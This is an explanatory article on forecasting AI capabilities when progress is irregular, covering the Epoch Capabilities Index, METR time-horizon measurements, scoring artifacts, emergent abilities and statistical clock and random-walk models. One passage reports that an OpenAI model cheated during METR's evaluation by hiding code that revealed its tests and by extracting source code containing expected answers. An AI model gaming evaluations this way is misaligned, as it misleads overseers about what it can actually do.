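# Forecasting AI capabilities when progress is irregular

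## What is being forecast, and the ways progress can be irregular

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. Officials use these estimates to set policy, investors to commit capital, and laboratory leaders to plan research. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, and the evidence for it is the system's success on a defined set of tasks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

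The most common statistical method is to plot past scores against time and extend the line. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, using the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat this success as an exception and suspect that vague targets are part of the reason most other attempts did badly. "High-level machine intelligence", a common target in expert surveys, has no accepted rating scale like the one for chess.

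### A quantity, a date and a probability distribution

A forecast can be checked later only if it specifies what will be measured, when, and how likely each outcome is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes such a forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The forecast is for the score of the next model to set a record, assuming its developer releases it on 31 December 2026. The central estimate is 169.9 and the 90% interval runs from 166.2 to 176.3, with a 5% chance of a score below that range and a 5% chance of one above it.

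The distribution is the easiest part of a forecast to leave out, but without it nobody can say whether a score of 168 would count as a hit or a miss. It also shows how uncertainty about a score becomes uncertainty about a date. Epoch AI's central line reaches 165 points at the end of August 2026. The upper edge of the interval reaches 165 at the end of April, and the lower edge at the end of November. An uncertainty of about eight points in the score therefore corresponds to about seven months in the date.

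### The inputs and how they combine

Three inputs go into training a model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. *Data* is the text, code and, increasingly, self-generated practice from which the model learns. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. For example, developers can now match AlexNet, an image classifier that set the standard in 2012, with far fewer operations (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same improvement as the capability gained each year from a fixed amount of compute.

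*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If *T* is training compute and *A* is efficiency relative to some starting year, then

effective compute = *A* × *T*.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes effective compute as the raw computation a developer would need to reach the same performance if nobody had improved the algorithms. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models about four years apart, training compute rose from about 1.9 × 10²¹ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 10,000-fold. If efficiency also tripled every year, it rose about 80-fold over those four years, and effective compute rose about 800,000-fold. Improvements that developers make after the main training run bring the total increase closer to ten million-fold.

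The formula treats efficiency and compute as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this explicit by writing capability as a function of *A* × *T* alone, so doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. This assumption is convenient but probably too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down a measured 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 into a factor of 2,700 from changes that depend on scale and a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that do not. If most of *A* helps only in large training runs, a forecaster cannot project efficiency growth while holding compute fixed.

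The factors are also linked through the compute available for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that this compute determines how fast algorithms improve, in which case a chip shortage slows both *T* and *A*. The product has no separate term for data, so a forecaster who relies on the formula is assuming that enough data will be available.

### Why the axis is logarithmic

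An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The time a quantity takes to double is its *doubling time*.

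If a system has a horizon of one hour and that horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, takes a little over five doublings, or 37 months. On an ordinary axis, the early points lie almost flat along the bottom and the last ones rise steeply, even though the doubling time is constant. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same height, so the points form a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the slope of that line, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach 40 hours after 21 months instead of 37.

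The ECI does not need to be put on a log scale because it is in effect already logarithmic. The estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so the index rises linearly when effective compute grows exponentially.

### Five kinds of irregularity

AI progress has seldom stayed on its trend line. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the history of AI as "mercurial", with surprising breakthroughs followed by droughts. That word can describe five patterns, each of which looks different on a graph.

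*Noise* is scatter around the trend. How far one point falls from the line has no effect on later points. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.9 on the ECI, against 126.2 for the March version. This drop doesn't show that AI had gone backwards, because the 90% intervals of the two scores overlap and the highest score to date did not change.

A *break* is a lasting change in a trend. It can be a *shift of level*, where the trend line jumps up or down once and then continues at its old slope, or a *change of slope*, where the line has no gap but climbs at a different rate afterwards. The best-known break in AI, which combined the two, came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, language models that work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a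 jump in level and a trend two to three times as steep. On the release date, Epoch's trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are about 4.7 ECI points apart, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

Progress may have sped up since then without much of a sudden jump. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

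A *jump* is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. On a graph it looks like a shift of level, only far taller. The arrival of reasoning models was not a jump by this definition, because it was worth only nine months of progress. Mathematics offers a better candidate. OpenAI's researchers had tested their models on open problems for more than a year. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that groundbreaking results came one after another once they moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better; GPT-4 stood at about 0.91. The newer model looks like a jump on a graph of open problems solved, but on a graph of loss it is one more point on a steeply falling curve.

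A *plateau* is a stretch in which a measure stops rising, or nearly so. GPT-4 set an ECI record of 126.2 in March 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the record had risen only to 126.5. Inputs can stall too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and attributed this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to cheaper ways of turning compute into performance.

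Plateaus are also the easiest irregularity to misread, because a measure can stay flat while capabilities improve. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became much more capable over the same period. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. According to his figures, as given in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

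### Why the kind matters

Each kind of irregularity calls for a different response, and choosing the wrong one causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year and its trend line stands at 150 today. A new model scores 155. What should the forecast for two years from now be?

If the extra five points are noise, the trend line still holds and the forecast is 170. If they are a shift in level, the line moves up with the same slope and the forecast is 175. If the trend instead steepened to 20 points a year six months ago, today's score would also be 155, but the forecast would be 195. The same score fits all three forecasts, and the lowest and highest differ by two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

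The other two kinds, jumps and plateaus, require more than redrawing a trend line. Past points on a trend give almost no warning of a jump, so a forecaster has to estimate its chance and size separately and widen the upper end of the distribution to match. For a plateau, the slope matters less than whether the cause is temporary, such as a wait for new data centres, and whether other measures have also flattened.

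The kinds of irregularity are hard to tell apart with few data points. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is based on only 13 record-setting releases. Claude Fable 5 set the last of those records, 162.5, in June 2026. No model had beaten it in the data of 1 September, when the trend line had reached about 165. The shortfall was within the 90% interval, and it was impossible to tell from the scores alone whether it was noise or the first months of a plateau.

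The same ambiguity arose in the METR study, but in the opposite direction. The results for public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, on an otherwise unchanged trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that this reading was valid. Once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, the results showed a steeper slope instead of a step.

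Even the date of a break is open to dispute. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began accelerating in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the time horizon in October. Either reasoning models were not the only cause, or the data are too sparse to date a break to within half a year.

### The score and what it will mean

Forecasters need to separate how high a score will be from what that score will mean in practice, because a good answer to the first question does not answer the second. Log-perplexity, for example, follows a fairly predictable curve, but its consequences are not predictable. In OpenAI's essay on perplexity, Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he does not know what those capabilities will be and that OpenAI may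 not be testing for them.

Part of the difficulty is that the scales have no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, so a five-point gain at one point on the scale need not be the same improvement as a five-point gain at another. A straight line on the index would then not be enough to show steady progress. Developers can also train towards a popular test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability.

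A capability can also arrive before its effects do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is used in products and workflows, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The content of the tests also matters. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but with only about a year of earlier data, the analysis could easily have missed one.

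## Choosing a measure that neither invents nor hides jumps

A plot of scores against dates depends on the test as well as the AI systems. An uneven test can make steady progress look like a jump, and a test that is too easy can hide a real one. The time horizon is a good measure for studying both problems because METR publishes its data and outside statisticians have analyzed the estimates in detail.

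### From successes to minutes

GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, could write whole programs. No existing test was easy enough for the first and hard enough for the second, so METR combined three sets of tasks and measured them all by the time a human expert needs. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest gives experts eight hours.

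Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. METR writes the tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. The suite has 228 of them, and a program marks each result as a success or a failure.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable measurements and relies on an expert's estimate.
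3. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times without help. How long the system takes doesn't matter.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results, with the probability of success falling as the human time rises.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve passes through 50%.

For a system with a probability *p* of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve is

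log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* is the system's ability and *β* is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. A system with *α* = 3.6 and *β* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. It completes about 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of 256-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, so a forecaster should check which percentage a chart uses.

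This calculation does not use release dates, so the exponential rise of horizons over time is a finding about the data, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. They do show that repeated attempts carry less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but this happens in 83%.

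### A flat stretch in the ruler

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that cannot fall as human time rises. In a second version, they inferred each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it, then examined how that difficulty varies with human time. The second version uses item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together.

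A flexible curve will always fit old data better, so models should be compared on tasks that were not used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. Keeping each family in a single group prevents a model from being scored on near-copies of the tasks used to fit it. Both of their models predicted better than the straight line under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems the difference is within the margin of error, so the evidence for their models depends on the pooled results.

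The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although a log axis shows both tenfold increases as equal. A system at the lower edge of the flat stretch needs only a small improvement to cross most of it, which a chart in minutes would show as a jump.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's curve is therefore a fair record of how software ability has grown, and the problem is with its labels in minutes, mainly those in the middle of the range.

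The human-time labels matter again when a forecaster extends the line past the longest existing tasks, about 30 hours in this suite, because difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly with task length there too. In other kinds of work, human time may hardly predict AI success. METR found a low correlation between the two when it tried the method on video understanding.

### When the hard tasks run out

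Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a system solves nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is at or beyond the longest tasks tested, and few data constrain the curve.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to this limit. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks it did much to spread the impression that AI was speeding up. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5, which was ten weeks older and had a horizon of about five hours, but the test could not show by how much. The interval ranged from barely any improvement to almost four doublings in those ten weeks.

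In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its task suite from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated again by early March. She added that it has few of the longest tasks, and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

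Cotra's own forecast shows how a test's ceiling can hide progress. In mid-January she had put the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought 24 hours far too low, partly because of the Opus 4.6 estimate and partly because, outside the test, agents were already writing web browsers and compilers that would take a person weeks or months. She also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

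Adding harder tasks does not fix every measurement problem at the top of the range. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. A single horizon for such a model therefore partly reflects that choice. In some interim submissions, the model had hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model running in the same agent software.

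### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its response to saturation on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on a new suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier seven-month doubling time.

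The new suite has a higher ceiling, but its human times are mostly estimates. If the estimators overstate every task's time by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps the same slope. If they overstate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the line becomes too steep and the doubling time too short. More AI attempts would not reduce this error, so the interval around the trend may not reflect it.

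Results on work that needs judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and METR placed it "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, before the update, METR (2026) had already included a set of conceptual arguments among the five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5.

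There are too few judgement tasks to estimate how quickly ability on them is growing. The 3.6-month figure covers only work that a computer or a clear rule can check, so a forecaster who applies it to choosing research directions assumes that both kinds of ability improve at the same rate. The improvement on evaluation design shows only that judgement is improving.

### Does "exponential" depend on the axis?

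Gregory Lewis argues that no scale of capability has equal intervals. He thinks the straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon show the same progress on different scales. Across METR's results, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved, so progress that looks steady as a percentage looks explosive as a time horizon.

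Minutes are also an odd unit of capability. METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, those ten weeks would have added more than the entire earlier history of computing. Lewis suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs rises more and more steeply as a problem approaches the limit of their ability, so tasks spaced evenly in difficulty are spaced exponentially in human time.

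A forecaster can accept most of this and keep forecasting. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete a week's work alone needs a measure that is meaningful at that point, and working time is, since employers pay for it by the hour. Lewis grants that economic value may be the least bad unit available. But the forecaster has to drop the claim that capability itself, in some undefined unit, is growing exponentially.

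The choice of axis still affects the forecast, because a straight line on one axis is a curve on another. A line through percentage scores must stop at 100%, while a line through log horizons can continue. Neither axis is right by definition, so a back-test is needed to show which one's straight line better predicts later results.

The choice of axis affects abrupt breaks less than it affects the general shape of a curve. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on a certain day. Any smooth stretching of the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the pace still doubles. So smooth stretching cannot create a sudden acceleration like the one Epoch AI found in 2024.

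Joining two different sets of tasks in one measure could make steady progress look like acceleration, and Lewis thinks he has found such a join in METR's tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter come from a set of very short actions, and most of the rest from a set of longer ones. The best systems moved from one set to the other at about the time the trend steepened. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, the trend would steepen at the join even if progress were steady. He sees a similar risk in the ECI, where benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is a single test and has no such join.

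Lewis supports this with an experiment. When he altered METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. A single slope evidently describes the whole suite poorly.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis meets only part of this objection. Its ability estimates do not rely on a linear scale, and they still follow METR's published curve. But the model assumes that all tasks separate strong and weak systems equally sharply, which is the assumption in dispute. The 2024 acceleration probably reflects a real change, given how much the new reasoning models could do, but its size will remain uncertain until someone refits the data with a separate slope for each set of tasks.

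### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument was also about scoring. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for instance, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

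Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in measured ability often come from the scoring method. If a ten-symbol answer counts only when every symbol is right, an even rise in accuracy per symbol from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic, the curve became smooth.

Scores that give partial credit remove many apparent jumps, but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit, so some thresholds reflect changes in the models and not just the choice of score.

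A jump in pass-or-fail scores can still matter even if it disappears when partial credit is given. A program that is nine-tenths correct may not run, and its user cares whether it runs. Partial-credit scores give better early warning, but pass-or-fail scores are often closer to what people will notice.

Time horizons involve similar arithmetic. Lewis suggests that a long task resembles a chain of short ones, all of which must succeed. A system with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so under this model exponential growth in the horizon and a steady percentage decline in the error rate describe the same progress.

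### The same systems at work

A measure can be regular and still be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin even claims that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences between the benchmark and ordinary work that METR had itself acknowledged: in the benchmark, a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes carry a penalty.

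OpenAI has since estimated, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that the share of its own researchers' tasks that agents completed unaided rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

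Ramez Naam, an author and investor, takes such data as proof that the famous charts are misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one, and Naam says the gap is growing.

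Part of the gap comes from differences in what the charts measure. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the estimates at OpenAI reflect how long its own researchers would take, adjusting for this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The high figures were also converted from an index rather than measured as horizons, so they include conversion error.

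The growth rate matters more, since exponential growth would close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. The measured growth depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's two time bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

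These calculations are rough, because a line can always be fitted to two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the two bands. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

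Still, Naam's main point holds for forecasts about research inside AI companies. The horizon on a clean test is a poor guide to the length of task a researcher can hand over without supervising. The test can still be useful for forecasting, because a measure that greatly overstates that length can still give early notice of a change in the pace of progress.

### Checks to run on a trend

The simplest check is to plot the same systems by percentage of tasks solved, by log horizon and by estimated ability. If an acceleration shows up on only one of these plots, it probably comes from the choice of measure. If it shows up on all three, the forecaster can then check which tasks the systems had begun to solve at that date, in case the acceleration falls where two sets of tasks meet.

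Dropping the newest points shows how much of a trend rests on the least certain data. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours six months later, which gives a doubling time of three months. With Opus 4.5 as the last point instead, the doubling time is nearly five months. The interval for Opus 4.6 gives doubling times from about six weeks to more than seven months. A forecaster who gets such different answers should report the range and wait for better measurements before announcing a break in the trend.

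Comparing two measures can help if they are different enough. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and the Russian report gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's in-house version. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates would imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to METR's 3.6. This agreement is limited evidence, since both measures draw heavily on code and other checkable work and could share the same flaw. OpenAI's record of tasks from its own staff is a more independent comparison, and it shows a slower pace.

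Finally, a forecaster needs to know whether the data include unreleased models. Charts usually date a model by its release, which can come months after training ends. If a company improves steadily but holds one model back for half a year, the public record will show a plateau and then a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's study of Anthropic had access to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. A forecast should therefore state whether it covers only public models or all models, because the two answers may differ by several months of progress when the forecast comes due.

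## Clock-like and cloud-like models of progress compared

Even on a well-chosen measure, a trend is worth extending only if past progress helps predict future progress. Some forecasters think AI progress follows its trend line almost like clockwork, while others think it is too irregular for the line to be of much use. Philosophers and political scientists debated the same two views long before anyone plotted time horizons, and statistical models let forecasters check both against data.

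### Popper's clouds and clocks

The philosopher of science Karl Popper drew the contrast in his essay "Of Clouds and Clocks". He imagined a line with the most disorderly systems at the left end and the most orderly at the right. His best example of a clock was the solar system, and he placed pendulums and motor cars near it. His example of a cloud was a swarm of gnats, in which each insect flies at random except that it turns back when it strays too far from the others. The weather and human societies also belong towards the disorderly end.

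Almond and Genco (1977), in *Clouds, Clocks, and the Study of Politics*, retell how opinion shifted between the clock and cloud views. Newton's success persuaded most thinkers that every cloud was really a clock that nobody yet understood. In the 1920s, quantum theory changed the prevailing view to one in which every clock is a cloud to some degree.

Popper thought that neither view could explain how people act on reasons. The Information Philosopher, a philosophy website, reproduces his discussion of a model by the physicist Arthur Compton, in which an amplifier turns a single quantum jump into an explosion. The model was meant to illustrate a momentous decision, but Popper replied that it was more like tossing a penny. He wanted something between chance and necessity, which he called *plastic control*, in contrast to "cast-iron" control, which would allow no exceptions. Under plastic control,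 people's aims and theories steer what they do, but people can also criticise and drop those aims.

The Stanford political scientists Almond and Genco argued that politics is a system of plastic controls. A government's order limits what citizens do but doesn't fully determine it, because citizens have memories, goals and strategies of their own. The regularities their choices produce are therefore "soft", meaning they hold for a time and then decay as people learn.

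Almond and Genco's main example is voting. Studies of American elections in the 1950s and early 1960s found that party loyalty and the candidate's image explained most votes and that issues were secondary. When researchers brought in data from the 1930s and the late 1960s, issues mattered far more. The supposed law had described only one prosperous and politically quiet period. Almond and Genco add that social science can speed up the decay of such regularities, since people also learn from published research.

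For a forecaster, this claim is about how quickly data lose their predictive value. If regularities decay, a trend fitted to the last few years should predict better than one fitted to a long history. The claim may not apply to systems that engineers deliberately build, but this prediction can be tested on any technology with a long enough record.

The terms "clock-like" and "cloud-like" are borrowed when applied to AI progress, since forecasters use them to sort questions. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* passes on the advice of Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, to skip "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb answers well enough, and "cloud-like" ones, which defeat even elaborate statistics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* repeats this advice and discusses what the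 tournaments can teach AI forecasters, but it does not say whether AI progress is more like a clock or a cloud. How hard a question is also depends on its time horizon. According to AI Impacts, geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five. Statistical versions of the clock-like and cloud-like models have to account for the time horizon too.

### Three models

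Let *y*ₜ be the base-2 logarithm of some measure at time *t*, so an increase of 1 means the measure has doubled.

The clock is a straight line with scatter:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *μt* + *e*ₜ.

Here *μ* is the rate of progress and *e*ₜ is an error drawn independently each period, so a model that lands far above the trend line is almost no help in predicting the next model.

The simplest cloud is a process that takes random steps with no preferred direction:

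*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ.

The best forecast is the latest value, however far ahead the forecaster looks. This is a mild sort of cloud, because at least the latest value is useful. Coal is a real example. Over about 150 years its price, adjusted for inflation, has moved within a factor of three or so, and its history is statistically consistent with directionless steps, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

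A *random walk with drift* lies between the two. Each step is the average rate plus a shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

If there were no shocks, the clock and the random walk with drift would give the same forecasts. Under the clock, a surprise is noise, so the next AI model should fall back near the old trend line, whereas under the random walk a surprise shifts the level and progress continues from the new point.

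The choice of model can greatly change a forecast of solar power costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years of the data, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the forecast for the next year was sharply below the latest observation. This clock-like forecast assumes that the rise was temporary, whereas a random walk forecast would have started from the latest cost.

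### How uncertainty grows in a random walk

The random walk has a simple formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Suppose the forecaster stands at time *t* and looks *τ* steps ahead. The true future value will be

*y*ₜ₊τ = *y*ₜ + *μτ* + (the sum of *τ* future shocks).

The forecaster does not know *μ* and estimates it as the average of the last *m* steps. Call the estimate *μ̂*. The forecast is *y*ₜ + *μ̂τ*. Subtracting it from the true value leaves an error with two parts:

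error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + (the sum of *τ* future shocks).

Let each shock have variance *σ*² and be independent of the others. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the second part has variance *σ*²*τ*. The estimate *μ̂* is an average of *m* steps, so its variance is *σ*²/*m*. Multiplying an error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², so the first part has variance *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent too, and therefore

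variance of the forecast error = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The term *τ* comes from the accumulation of future shocks, which more data cannot reduce. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, where the forecast extends as far forward as the data go back, and beyond that point the error from the rate is larger.

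When the record is short, a single odd reading at either end can skew the whole forecast, because the average of *m* steps is the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, and the points in between cancel out. The forecaster also has to estimate *σ*. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the ratio of expected squared error to estimated variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which adds about 10% with 24 past steps and doubles the ratio with five.

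### A worked example

Suppose a capability measure has risen by an average of 0.25 doublings a month for 24 months, or one doubling every four months, with an error of 0.35 doublings. In the clock model, the error is the scatter of scores around the trend line, and in the random walk, it is the scatter of monthly steps around their average.

Twelve months ahead, the clock and the random walk give the same central forecast of 12 × 0.25 = 3 doublings, or an 8-fold rise. The random walk's variance is 0.35² × (12 + 144/24) = 0.35² × 18, so its standard deviation is about 1.5 doublings. The range within one standard deviation of the central forecast is therefore a rise of about 3-fold to 22-fold.

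The clock model's variance is 0.35² multiplied by roughly 1.5, of which 1 comes from the scatter of the new score and 0.5 from uncertainty about the fitted line. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.43 doublings, which gives a range of about 6-fold to 11-fold.

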